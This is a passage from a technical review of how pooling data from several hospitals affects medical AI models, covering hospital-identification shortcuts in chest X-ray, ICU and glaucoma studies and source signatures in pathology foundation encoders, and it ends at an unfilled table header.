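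## Supervised training on pooled, labelled data

Supervised studies often compare a model trained on pooled labelled data with models trained on each cohort alone, a comparison that pre-training studies leave out. Researchers test all the models at a hospital that supplied no training data. The pooled model has usually done about as well there as the best single-cohort model, although in one recent study it did no better than the average single-cohort model.

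These results apply only partly to pre-training, because a supervised model learns from diagnoses. If a disease is more common at one hospital, recognising the hospital helps the model predict the diagnosis. Label-free pre-training on images or tracings doesn't reward this, though contrastive learning with mixed batches can reward recognising the source for a different reason. Supervised training also needs pooled labels to mean the same thing everywhere, which isn't an issue with unlabelled scans.

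### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and 40% of A's patients have pneumonia but only 5% of B's. A model that recognises only the hospital gives every patient at A the same high score and every patient at B the same low one. The two hospitals together have 450 patients with pneumonia and 1,550 without, so the AUROC is calculated over 697,500 pairs, each containing one patient with pneumonia and one without.

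| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 380,000 | Correct |
| A | A | 240,000 | Tied |
| B | B | 47,500 | Tied |
| B | A | 30,000 | Wrong |

Ties count as half, so the AUROC on the pooled data is (380,000 + 143,750) / 697,500, or 0.75. Within either hospital every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The ability to tell A from B doesn't help at a third hospital, and it could do harm if some of that hospital's machines resemble A's, because the model may then rank patients by machine.

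Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this effect in real X-rays. They trained networks on data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. Pneumonia prevalence was 1.2% at NIH and 34.2% at Mount Sinai, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set. They used data from a third source, a network of hospitals in Indiana, only for testing.

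| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled model did about as well within each hospital as the model trained there, so nearly all of its large overall improvement, to 0.931, came from telling the two hospitals apart. A test set that mixes the training hospitals can therefore make pooling look much better than it is.

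The pooled model did better in Indiana than both single-source models. Zech and colleagues emphasise that it did significantly worse there than on the combined test set, but the comparison with the single-source models is more relevant to pooling. The result is weak evidence for pooling, since Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

To isolate the effect of prevalence, they also built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall prevalence was always 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. The third column below shows the results of the calculation from the example above.

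| Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | AUROC from hospital alone | Model's AUROC, both hospitals | Model's AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the gap in prevalence widened, in either direction, the score rose on the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. Each Indiana score is uncertain by about 0.09, so the consistent order of the scores is more convincing than any single difference. The experiment shows that a prevalence gap can make a model trained on pooled data perform worse at an outside hospital, but it included no model trained on one hospital's data, so it can't show whether such pooling is worse than using a single source.

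Networks can easily identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. Zech and colleagues trained one that did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. Another network separated X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department with no errors. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Even data from a single hospital can therefore let a network use where an X-ray was taken as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

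### Adding a second hospital

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often adding training data from a second hospital makes a model worse. They used four chest X-ray datasets and nine labels, which gave 108 combinations of a first hospital, a second hospital and a label. For each combination, they trained one network on data from only the first hospital and another on data from both, then tested each network on patients from both hospitals. They divided the test patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and scored each network by its accuracy in the group where it did worst.

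Adding the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of the 108 cases (43%). Cutting the pool to the size of the first hospital's data raised the share to 51%. These results are surprising because the second hospital also supplied test patients, which favoured pooling. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups where a guess based on the hospital would be right and fell in the groups where it would be wrong.

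For most diseases, the harm was greater when the disease was less common at the second hospital than at the first. Adding a hospital's data often worsened pneumonia detection but almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so recognising the hospital helps the network less.

One remedy is to discard healthy patients from the hospital with the lower prevalence until the prevalence matches at both. This improved the score in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had hurt, but the balanced pool beat the first hospital alone in only 33 of those. Balancing also lowered the score in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a hospital had helped, probably because it discards data.

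Worst-group accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the cut-off above which a network classifies a patient as sick. Adding many healthy patients to the training data lowers the network's predicted probabilities of disease, so it misses more sick patients even if it ranks everyone as well as before. Discarding healthy patients has the opposite effect. Some of the harm that Compton and colleagues found, and some of the benefit of balancing, may therefore come from a badly placed cut-off, which is easier to correct than a shortcut.

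The shortcut is most extreme when a source contains only positive cases. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with exams from a Canadian breast screening programme, fewer than 3% of which were suspicious. They added biopsied cases from two public collections, one of digital images from China and one of scanned films. All the healthy examples still came from Canada. On Canadian test patients, AUROC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with the Chinese cases, to 0.640 with the scanned films and to 0.620 with both.

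A classifier using the same embeddings separated the three sources almost perfectly, although Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues had prepared all the images the same way. The training method may have added to the damage. Every batch contained exactly 20 positive images, so the added cases replaced Canadian ones, and the head was probably trained on few of the subtle findings typical of screening.

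The encoder in this experiment was frozen, so all the harm arose in the prediction head. A hospital can still use an encoder pre-trained on many cohorts but train the head only on its own labels, which removes this shortcut between hospitals.

### Pools compared with their best members

Intensive care researchers have run larger tests at unseen hospitals. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues harmonised 334,812 stays from four sources: a Dutch hospital, a Swiss hospital, the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV, and the many US hospitals in eICU. They trained networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. On each source, they compared networks trained on one of the other three sources with a network trained on all three.

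Single-source networks sometimes lost as much as 0.21 in AUROC when applied to a new source. The pooled network usually matched the best single-source network, with some exceptions for kidney injury. For sepsis in Boston, a network trained on eICU scored 0.769, the pooled network 0.787, and one trained in Boston about 0.82. Matching the best source is useful because a hospital without labels cannot tell in advance which source that is.

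Rockenschaub and colleagues think a bigger pool helps by making it more likely that at least one training hospital resembles the new one. This would explain why earlier studies found little loss in performance when they trained on some regions of eICU and tested on others. With so many hospitals in the data, almost every test hospital has a close match. Results from Shen and colleagues are consistent with this. In their comparison of 12 eICU hospitals, if a model trained only on one hospital's data performed well at the target hospital, adding that data to the target's own also tended to help (a correlation of 0.47).

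In a smaller Dutch study, *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) predicted which patients would die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. They trained models on data from two teaching hospitals, Maasstad and OLVG, separately and combined, then tested them at a third, Amsterdam University Medical Center. Scores are AUROC multiplied by 100.

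| Training data | All patients | Cardiac surgery | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 69.7 | 70.9 | 66.9 |
| OLVG | 70.5 | 75.6 | 66.1 |
| Maasstad and OLVG | 71.1 | 75.9 | 66.6 |
| Amsterdam itself | 76.5 | 77.3 | 68.1 |

The pooled model scored 0.6 points higher than the better single-source model, which is about as much as results varied between repeated splits of the data. The pool was also 1.5 times the size of OLVG's data. But the results by patient type fit the idea of a nearest source. Maasstad does not perform cardiac surgery, and its model did worst on cardiac surgery patients and slightly better than OLVG's on the others. The pooled model came close to the better single-source model in both groups.

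The local model's lead over the pooled one is 5.4 points overall but only about 1.5 within each group, so much of the overall lead must come from ranking patients in one group against patients in the other. In Amsterdam, 2.2% of cardiac surgery patients died or returned, compared with 9.2% of the others. The pooled model predicted averages of 6.8% and 9.3%, so it overestimated the risk for many cardiac patients. Correcting the predictions separately for each group might close part of the gap without retraining. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-hospital example, but here a model may properly use the type of surgery to make its predictions.

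The least favourable recent result for pooling comes from photographs of the eye. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five types of network on three public datasets of 485 to 705 images each. They held out each dataset in turn and compared networks trained on the other two combined against networks trained on either one alone. They also trained networks on a pool limited to the size of the smaller of its two source datasets. The table gives the average AUROC over the five networks and three random seeds.

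| Held-out dataset | Glaucoma prevalence in the two sources | Average single source | Better single source | Pool | Size-matched pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRIMA | 26% and 35% | 0.688 | 0.745 | 0.697 | 0.731 |
| ORIGA | 56% and 35% | 0.709 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.741 |
| RIM-ONE DL | 56% and 26% | 0.709 | 0.761 | 0.671 | 0.665 |
| Average | – | 0.702 | 0.743 | 0.695 | 0.712 |

On average, pooling made no clear difference. The full pool scored 0.007 below the average single source (confidence interval −0.036 to 0.023), and the size-matched pool scored 0.010 above it, with an interval that also includes zero. The full pool scored 0.048 below the better source but 0.034 above the worse one, so pooling protected against choosing the worse source.

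Across datasets, the size-matched pool gained most where its two sources had similar prevalence, gained less where they differed more, and lost 0.043 where one had more than twice the prevalence of the other. The shortcut would produce this pattern, but Rahman and colleagues did not test that explanation, and three overlapping comparisons cannot establish it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a network may learn the quirks of both datasets because plain pooling does not train it to ignore them.

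### Labels that do not match

Matching the prevalence does not help if the hospitals define the disease differently. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, a looser rule than the one at the other sites. Most of the hospital's X-rays also came from portable machines used for inpatients too unwell to go to the radiology department. Its prevalence of 34% therefore reflects both sicker patients and looser labels, and discarding healthy patients would not correct for either.

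Rahman and colleagues found one dataset that would have been risky to pool. On G1020, a public collection of 1,020 eye photographs, every network they had trained on other datasets scored close to 0.5, and networks trained on G1020 itself scored 0.52. Doctors look for glaucoma partly by comparing the size of the optic cup with that of the optic disc, and in G1020 this ratio was almost the same in eyes labelled healthy and eyes labelled diseased. The labels may be unreliable, or the cropped photographs may not show what the labels depend on. Training a network on a dataset by itself before pooling it, as they did, is an easy way to find such problems.

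A subtler mismatch may have harmed the sleep disorder models of Bertram and colleagues. Pooling hardly changed their AUROC when the task was to distinguish people with the isolated disorder from healthy people. When the task also included patients with Parkinson's disease, AUROC in the Danish cohort fell sharply, from 0.938 for the German model to 0.828 for a model trained on the German and Oxford cohorts, although Bertram and colleagues describe the AUROCs of the single-centre and pooled models as similar.

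One possible reason is that the Danish comparison group included people with Parkinson's disease who did not have the sleep disorder. Everyone with Parkinson's in the training pool had the disorder, so the model could have learned to treat signs of Parkinson's as signs of the disorder. This explanation is tentative because the pool contained only eight recordings from people with Parkinson's, and the Danish comparison group contained only 15 recordings.

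Results at a fixed cut-off were mixed. The next table lists the single-centre model's score first and the pooled model's second. F1 combines the share of sick patients a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. Balanced accuracy weights the sick and the healthy equally. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Test cohort | Parkinson's patients included? | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Brier score |
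|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | No | 0.890, 0.910 | 0.810, 0.769 | 0.08, 0.12 |
| Oxford | Yes | 0.894, 0.915 | 0.810, 0.731 | 0.09, 0.12 |
| Danish | No | 0.957, 0.957 | 0.961, 0.961 | 0.06, 0.09 |
| Danish | Yes | 0.900, 0.919 | 0.759, 0.815 | 0.09, 0.14 |

In Oxford, the pooled model presumably found more patients but gave more false alarms, which would raise F1 and lower balanced accuracy. Its probabilities were less accurate in all four tests. Rockenschaub and colleagues also found that pooled models often overestimated risk at a new hospital, even where their AUROC held up. A pool's average prevalence may not match that of any real hospital, so a new site should expect to recalibrate a pooled model with some of its own labels.

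### Algorithms designed to generalise

Plain pooling minimises the average error over all the training data and ignores where each patient came from. Rockenschaub and colleagues compared it with five algorithms that use this information to favour patterns that hold at every source. GroupDRO gives more weight to the source on which the model performs worst, and VREx penalises differences in error between sources. CORAL makes the features from different sources statistically similar, and Fishr does the same for the gradients, the signals that update the network. MLDG holds out some of the training sources at each step to simulate a move to a new hospital. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four unseen sources.

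| Method | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| GroupDRO | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| CORAL | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| MLDG | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| VREx | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Fishr | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

None of the algorithms was consistently better than plain pooling. GroupDRO was significantly better in 2 of 12 tests and never significantly worse. VREx produced the largest single gain, from 0.683 to 0.754 for kidney injury at the Swiss hospital, but on eICU it lowered the score for the same task from 0.804 to 0.656. Three training sources may have been too few for the algorithms to distinguish stable patterns from local ones.

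A later study had more sources and found small gains. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used nine intensive-care databases with 400,000 patients. Anchor regression adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

Σₑ [ Σᵢ rᵢ² + (γ − 1) · nₑ · r̄ₑ² ]

Here rᵢ is the prediction error for one observation, nₑ is the number of observations from source e, and r̄ₑ is the average error there. The penalty applies to a model that predicts too high at one hospital and too low at another, even if the errors cancel out overall. With γ = 1 the penalty disappears, leaving plain pooling.

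Londschien and colleagues also built a version based on decision trees. With a suitable γ, it reduced the squared error in predicting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, by about 1% on four unseen databases and by about 3% at a Chinese children's hospital. Choosing γ is difficult, however. Leave-one-cohort-out testing usually selected a value between 1 and 4, which was too low for the most unusual targets, where the method can help most.

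Simpler measures can improve generalisation more than pooling does. In the glaucoma study, stronger random colour variation in the training images raised the average AUROC on outside datasets from 0.702 to 0.754 without a second data source. Adjusting every image to the colour statistics of the training set worked equally well. Both methods address acquisition differences directly, whereas pooling two datasets gives the network only two examples of how cameras can differ.

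Londschien and colleagues also measured how many local patients it takes to match a model trained on outside data, as in the ICareFM evaluation. At the Chinese children's hospital it took fewer than 100, although the outside model had learned from six large databases, most of them limited to adults. A hospital with very few local patients does best to use the outside model unchanged. With more patients, it does better to refit that model to its own data, until it has enough data to train on those alone. It reaches that point sooner when the outside hospitals resemble it less.

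## Comparisons of released pathology models

Developers have released many pathology encoders pre-trained on microscope slides, some from a single cancer centre and others from dozens of hospitals. An encoder's embeddings can contain a source signature, which is information that reveals which hospital or device an image came from. If pooled pre-training teaches an encoder to ignore differences between hospitals, encoders pre-trained on slides from more hospitals should have weaker signatures. All the released encoders have a source signature, but its strength does not follow this pattern. One encoder pre-trained on slides from a single hospital has a weaker signature than several pre-trained on slides from many.

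### How laboratories mark their slides

To make a digital slide, technicians preserve the tissue, cut a thin section, stain it and scan it. The usual stain, haematoxylin and eosin, turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink. The exact shades depend on the dyes, the timing and the thickness of the section. The scanner also affects the image's colour balance, sharpness and compression.

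Differences between hospitals' slides are often visible to the naked eye. Several of the studies below use Camelyon, a collection of lymph node slides from Dutch hospitals. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, show that the Camelyon images from Utrecht are much more purple than those from Nijmegen. The two hospitals also used scanners from different manufacturers.

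Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, mapped the Phikon-v2 encoder's embeddings of images from five Camelyon hospitals. Images from three hospitals with the same scanner model formed one cluster, while those from the other two hospitals, each with a different scanner, formed separate clusters. The clusters were unrelated to whether the tissue contained cancer. The scanner probably mattered more here than the staining, since the three hospitals whose images clustered together had separate laboratories.

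### The robustness index

A scanned slide is too large for an encoder to process at once, so developers cut it into small square images called tiles, and the encoder produces an embedding for each. The robustness index measures whether tiles with similar embeddings tend to have the same tissue class (such as tumour or healthy tissue) or come from the same hospital. For each tile, the calculation finds the k tiles with the most similar embeddings, known as its nearest neighbours, and sorts them into four groups.

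| | Same hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Same tissue class | Ignored | Evidence for biology |
| Other tissue class | Evidence for the hospital | Ignored |

Neighbours that share both the class and the hospital are ignored because either could explain the similarity. The index adds up the evidence over all tiles:

index = biology neighbours / (biology neighbours + hospital neighbours)

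The index runs from 0, when every counted neighbour shares the tile's hospital but not its tissue class, to 1, when every counted neighbour shares its tissue class but not its hospital. Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A has ten nearest neighbours: five tumour tiles from A, two tumour tiles from B and three healthy tiles from A. The five tumour tiles from A match on both and are not counted, so the tile's index is 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.4. This means the hospital has slightly more influence than the tissue class.

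*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) introduced the index with a different definition. It divided the number of neighbours of the same class by the number from the same hospital, which gives 7/8, or 0.875, in the example. This version has no upper limit, and a value above 1 means that biology dominates. Neighbours that share both the class and the hospital count towards both numbers, which pulls the result towards 1. With 45 such neighbours instead of five, the old index would be 0.98 and the new one would still be 0.4. Figures from the two versions therefore can't be compared.

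The newer index has a weakness of its own. A tile contributes only if at least one of its k neighbours falls into one of the two informative groups. On Camelyon, where k was 11, Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of tiles contributed, and that the share depended on the encoder. They propose a margin that covers every tile. It searches outwards from a tile until it has found the five nearest neighbours in each informative group, then compares the average distances:

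margin = (d_hospital − d_biology) / (d_hospital + d_biology)

If the biology neighbours lie at an average distance of 0.2 and the hospital neighbours at 0.3, the margin is 0.2. A negative margin means the hospital neighbours are closer on average. The index and the median margin rank encoders in nearly the same order on Camelyon (rank correlation 0.95), so the missing tiles do not seem to have distorted the overall ranking much.

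### Every encoder carries a signature

De Jong and colleagues tested ten released encoders on 2,000 tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The tiles covered five cancer types and five medical centres. For every encoder, a linear classifier identified the centre from the embeddings with at least 93% accuracy, while its accuracy for cancer type ranged from 69% to 83%. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1 on the original definition, at 1.2.

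One classifier gives each tile the most common cancer type among its neighbours. If the hospital had no influence, about a fifth of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer would come from the same hospital as the tile. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025; final version in *Nature Communications*, 2026), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues tested 20 encoders on PathoROB, a later and larger benchmark with 28 classes of tissue from 34 medical centres. They found robustness deficits in all 20, with large differences between encoders. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, the hospital a sample came from could be identified from its embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital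 that the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

Grisi and colleagues also compared 20 encoders, using three of PathoROB's datasets. On Camelyon, the index ranged from 0.009 to 0.842. Random embeddings would score about 0.5 there, because the test uses equal numbers of tumour and healthy tiles from each of two hospitals. Even encoders with a low index had learned about cancer. For every encoder, Grisi and colleagues could use a tile's neighbours to tell tumour from healthy tissue with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.93. The encoders differed more in how strongly the hospital influenced the embeddings relative to tissue type. Even for Virchow2, one of the best, the hospital's influence matched or exceeded that of tissue type in 13% of tiles.

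For comparison, Grisi and colleagues included a version of DINOv2 pre-trained only on ordinary photographs. Its index on Camelyon was 0.561, higher than those of 12 of the 20 pathology encoders, so pre-training on tissue can leave an encoder more sensitive to the hospital than one trained on no slides. But the photograph encoder was slightly worse than all the others at recognising tumours, so a high index alone does not make an encoder useful.

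Most of these encoders were trained by self-distillation, which does not use the negatives that caused the shortcut in the electrocardiogram experiment, but a source signature still appeared. This may be because two crops of one tile share a stain and scanner, so information about the stain or scanner helps the student network match the teacher.

### More hospitals, more slides or better training?

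BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best in PathoROB, along with vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. This result doesn't separate the effect of encoder size from that of data variety, so it isn't clear evidence that pooling helps. The next table shows the slide count, sources and Camelyon index for six encoders. The indexes and most of the slide counts come from Grisi and colleagues.

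| Encoder | Source of the slides | Slides | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | Four collections, including TCGA | 177,000 | 0.842 |
| Virchow2 | A New York cancer centre and institutions in other countries | 3.1 million | 0.806 |
| Virchow | The same New York cancer centre alone | 1.5 million | 0.751 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 28 cancer centres in one US health network | 171,000 | 0.375 |
| UNI | Two Boston hospitals and a public tissue collection | 100,000 | 0.108 |
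| Phikon | TCGA | 6,000 | 0.009 |

TCGA combines slides from more than 140 institutions, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). Phikon, which was trained on TCGA, has the lowest index of all 20 encoders, while Virchow, which was trained on slides from one hospital, has one of the highest. Training on slides from many hospitals is therefore not enough to remove the signature. But Virchow is a much larger network and was trained on about 250 times as many slides, so the comparison does not show that a single source is better.

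The number of slides does not reliably predict the index either. Across all 20 encoders, its rank correlation with the index on Camelyon is 0.36. The correlation rises to 0.58 without the two Hibou encoders, which come from the same developer and have very low indexes despite learning from more than a million slides. Because the correlation depends so much on one developer's models, it is weak evidence about the effect of data.

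Pairs of related encoders are more informative, because fewer things differ between them.

| First encoder | Second encoder | Main differences in the second | Index, first and second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | H0-mini | Learned to copy a larger encoder's outputs | 0.009, 0.741 |
| UNI | CONCHv1.5 | Started from UNI, then learned from 1.26 million captioned images | 0.108, 0.774 |
| Phikon | Phikon-v2 | Almost ten times as many slides, a larger network and a newer objective | 0.009, 0.019 |
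| Virchow | Virchow2 | Twice as many slides, more institutions, more stains and a modified objective | 0.751, 0.806 |

Phikon and H0-mini are the most closely matched pair. Both have 86 million parameters and were trained on about 43 million tiles from some 6,000 TCGA slides, yet their indexes are near opposite ends of the scale. The training method therefore seems to matter far more than the number of hospitals in the corpus. However, H0-mini was trained to imitate an encoder that had been trained on 500,000 other slides, so it may have benefited indirectly from those slides. CONCHv1.5 was trained on captioned images from research articles and teaching material, which probably came from many laboratories. Variety in the data may have helped both H0-mini and CONCHv1.5, but neither model shows that adding unlabelled slides from more hospitals would have had the same effect.

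Pre-training on data that also appears in the test set can affect these rankings too. Midnight-12k, which was pre-trained only on TCGA, ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on PathoROB's TCGA data. Grisi and colleagues think this overlap explains part of its lead, though Phikon gained no such advantage from it.

### What diversity scores measure

Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2024) make the strongest published claim for variety, that "data diversity outweighs data volume", in *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology*. They compared 19 encoders on 31 tasks, such as predicting a tumour's mutations. They trained the heads on labels from TCGA and tested them on cohorts that none of the encoders had been pre-trained on, as in design (c).

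Diversity here means the range of organs and tissue sites in the corpus, not the range of hospitals. The correlations between test performance and the size or diversity of the corpus ranged from 0.29 to 0.74, and most were not statistically significant. For tasks about the appearance of tissue, the correlation was 0.74 with the number of tissue sites and 0.73 with the number of patients. These figures do not show that either matters more.

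The supplement to the published version (2025) calculates diversity scores for four corpora. One of them is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the corpus that comes from tissue type i. A corpus with only one tissue type scores 0, and one with 20 equally common types scores 4.32. Evenness divides H by the highest value possible for that number of types, so it runs from 0 to 1. The table compares these scores with the average AUROC over the 31 tasks in the 2024 version.

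| Encoder | Hospitals | Entropy | Evenness | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | Two, plus a public tissue collection | 4.03 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Virchow2 | One, plus institutions in other countries | 3.97 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Virchow | One | 3.31 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 28 | 2.21 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Prov-GigaPath draws on 28 cancer centres but has the least diverse corpus on this measure, because 45% of its slides show lung and 30% show colon. UNI has the most diverse corpus, although nearly all its named sources are in one city. The supplement suggests that training on such diverse data might make models more robust, but UNI has the lowest index of the four on Camelyon and does slightly worse than Prov-GigaPath on the 31 tasks.

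The scores also depend on how finely tissue types are divided. The entropy and evenness for Virchow2 imply about 25 types, but the same supplement lists about 175 tissue sites for Virchow2's corpus.

Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, also credit varied pre-training data. They measured how well 12 pathology encoders coped with images altered by noise, blur and colour changes. Robustness was only weakly related to the number of parameters and stopped improving beyond 300 to 600 million. They attribute the remaining differences to the variety of the data and to network design, but they did not measure how varied any corpus was. Phikon-v2 was among the most robust encoders in these tests but among the least robust on PathoROB, so an encoder can cope well with altered images and still be influenced by which hospital an image came from.

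All these comparisons are observational, and developers with more slides also tend to have larger networks, newer training objectives and more tissue types. Virchow2 has nearly all of these advantages. There are only about 20 encoders, several from the same developers, which is too few to separate the effects of these factors statistically.

### When the signature harms predictions

A source signature doesn't always cause errors. Neidlinger and colleagues found pen marks on 90% of the slides they sampled from one German cohort, and models built on some encoders focused on them. The marks did not bias the results overall because they were equally common in every class. Training rewards a head for using the signature only if the hospital helps to predict the label in the training data.

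PathoROB tests how much a model relies on hospital differences by varying the link between label and hospital, measured by Cramér's V. The numbers of training tiles from each class and each hospital stay the same, and only their combinations change. At V = 0, each hospital has the same mix of tumour and healthy tissue, and at V = 1, all the tumour tiles come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from the other. The test data have no such link, so any fall in accuracy as V rises comes from the model's reliance on hospital differences. For comparison, the gap in pneumonia prevalence between the two hospital sources that Zech and colleagues pooled would give a V of about 0.43 if each had supplied the same number of X-rays.

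Grisi and colleagues ran this test on all 20 encoders. Those with higher median margins lost less accuracy as V rose, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across the three datasets. The correlations fell to 0.64 to 0.85 at hospitals that had supplied no training data for the head, probably because new hospitals differ in other ways too. Researchers can therefore use these measurements to check for a shortcut before training a head, but they are a less reliable guide to performance at a new hospital.

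A diagnosis usually concerns a whole slide, so a model has to combine thousands of tiles. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) found that combining them does not average the signature away. The team froze six encoders and trained an aggregator, a network that combines the tile embeddings into one prediction for the slide, at five values of V. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over the range of V, for one of the two aggregators they tried; guessing would score 50.

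| Encoder | Skin | Lymph node | Breast | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 |
| UNI2 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| H-optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Kaiko | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 |

Accuracy fell as V rose for most encoders and tasks. CONCH and KEEP, the two vision-language encoders, did far better than the others on breast and lung cancer. They also had the highest robustness indexes of the six, but KEEP had the lowest score on the lymph node task, so a high index does not guarantee a high score. The scores combine the accuracy before the shortcut was introduced with the accuracy lost afterwards, so some of the differences may simply reflect how well an encoder suits the task.

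Encoders that produce one embedding for a whole slide have the same problem. Grisi and colleagues tested four of them on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals and found a positive median margin for only one.

### Removing the signature after pre-training

De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove information about the hospital from an embedding without bias, because hospitals treat different patients and that information probably overlaps with information about disease. Their concern applies especially to methods that use tissue from only one hospital for each patient.

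Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of every slide to match a reference before the encoder processes them. According to *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026), the slide a tile came from can still be identified from the tile's embedding after normalisation. Normalisation can also reduce accuracy. In *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer*, researchers trained heads on two public collections and tested them on 289 cases from Erlangen, Germany. Normalisation lowered the average AUROC from 0.753 to 0.701 with one encoder and from 0.761 to 0.688 with UNI.

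Varying the colours may work better than standardising them, although both worked equally well in the glaucoma study. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to an encoder using strongly altered images, and the resulting features showed fewer signs of which dataset the images came from. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, reports that several encoders performed well on new stains and scanners, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

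ComBat, a common batch-correction method, estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the numbers in an embedding, then reverses both effects. Carretero and colleagues applied it to all 48 combinations of encoder, aggregator and task. The score fell in 34 of them, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points. It rose in most of the lymph node cases and fell in 11 of the 12 breast cancer cases. When most tumours in the training data come from one hospital, the average difference between hospitals is partly a difference between tumour and healthy tissue, and a correction may remove both. BIFOLD reports more favourable results for PathoROB's own corrections, which substantially reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate it.

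Adversarial training adds a second head that predicts the hospital, and trains the features to make that prediction less accurate. It requires a record of where each slide came from, and researchers generally use it while training for a single task, so it does not produce an improved general-purpose encoder. It also carries the same risk as batch correction when disease and hospital are linked. A related method, CORAL, did no better than plain pooling in the intensive care study.

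### Fine-tuning on matched scans

The most successful methods train the encoder on the same tissue prepared or scanned in several ways. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) introduced ScanGen, a contrastive loss of this kind applied during task-specific training. It reduced scanner bias, but they tested it only on predicting one mutation in lung cancer and left the encoder unchanged.

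SPECTRA, from the November 2026 study that describes TCGA's 140 institutions, changes the encoder and needs no labels. It uses PLISM, a dataset of 46 human tissue types stained with 13 protocols and scanned on seven machines. Each combination of stain and scanner is one condition. A positive pair is the same spot of tissue under two conditions, and the negatives are other spots under the second condition. All candidates for a match therefore share a stain and a scanner, so recognising either does not help find the match, as with single-cohort batches in the electrocardiogram experiment. Training adjusts small add-on matrices that amount to less than 5% of the encoder's parameters.

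The next table shows the average index over three PathoROB datasets and the average AUROC over 38 classification tasks from CPTAC, a public collection of cancer data.

| Encoder | Index before | Index after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
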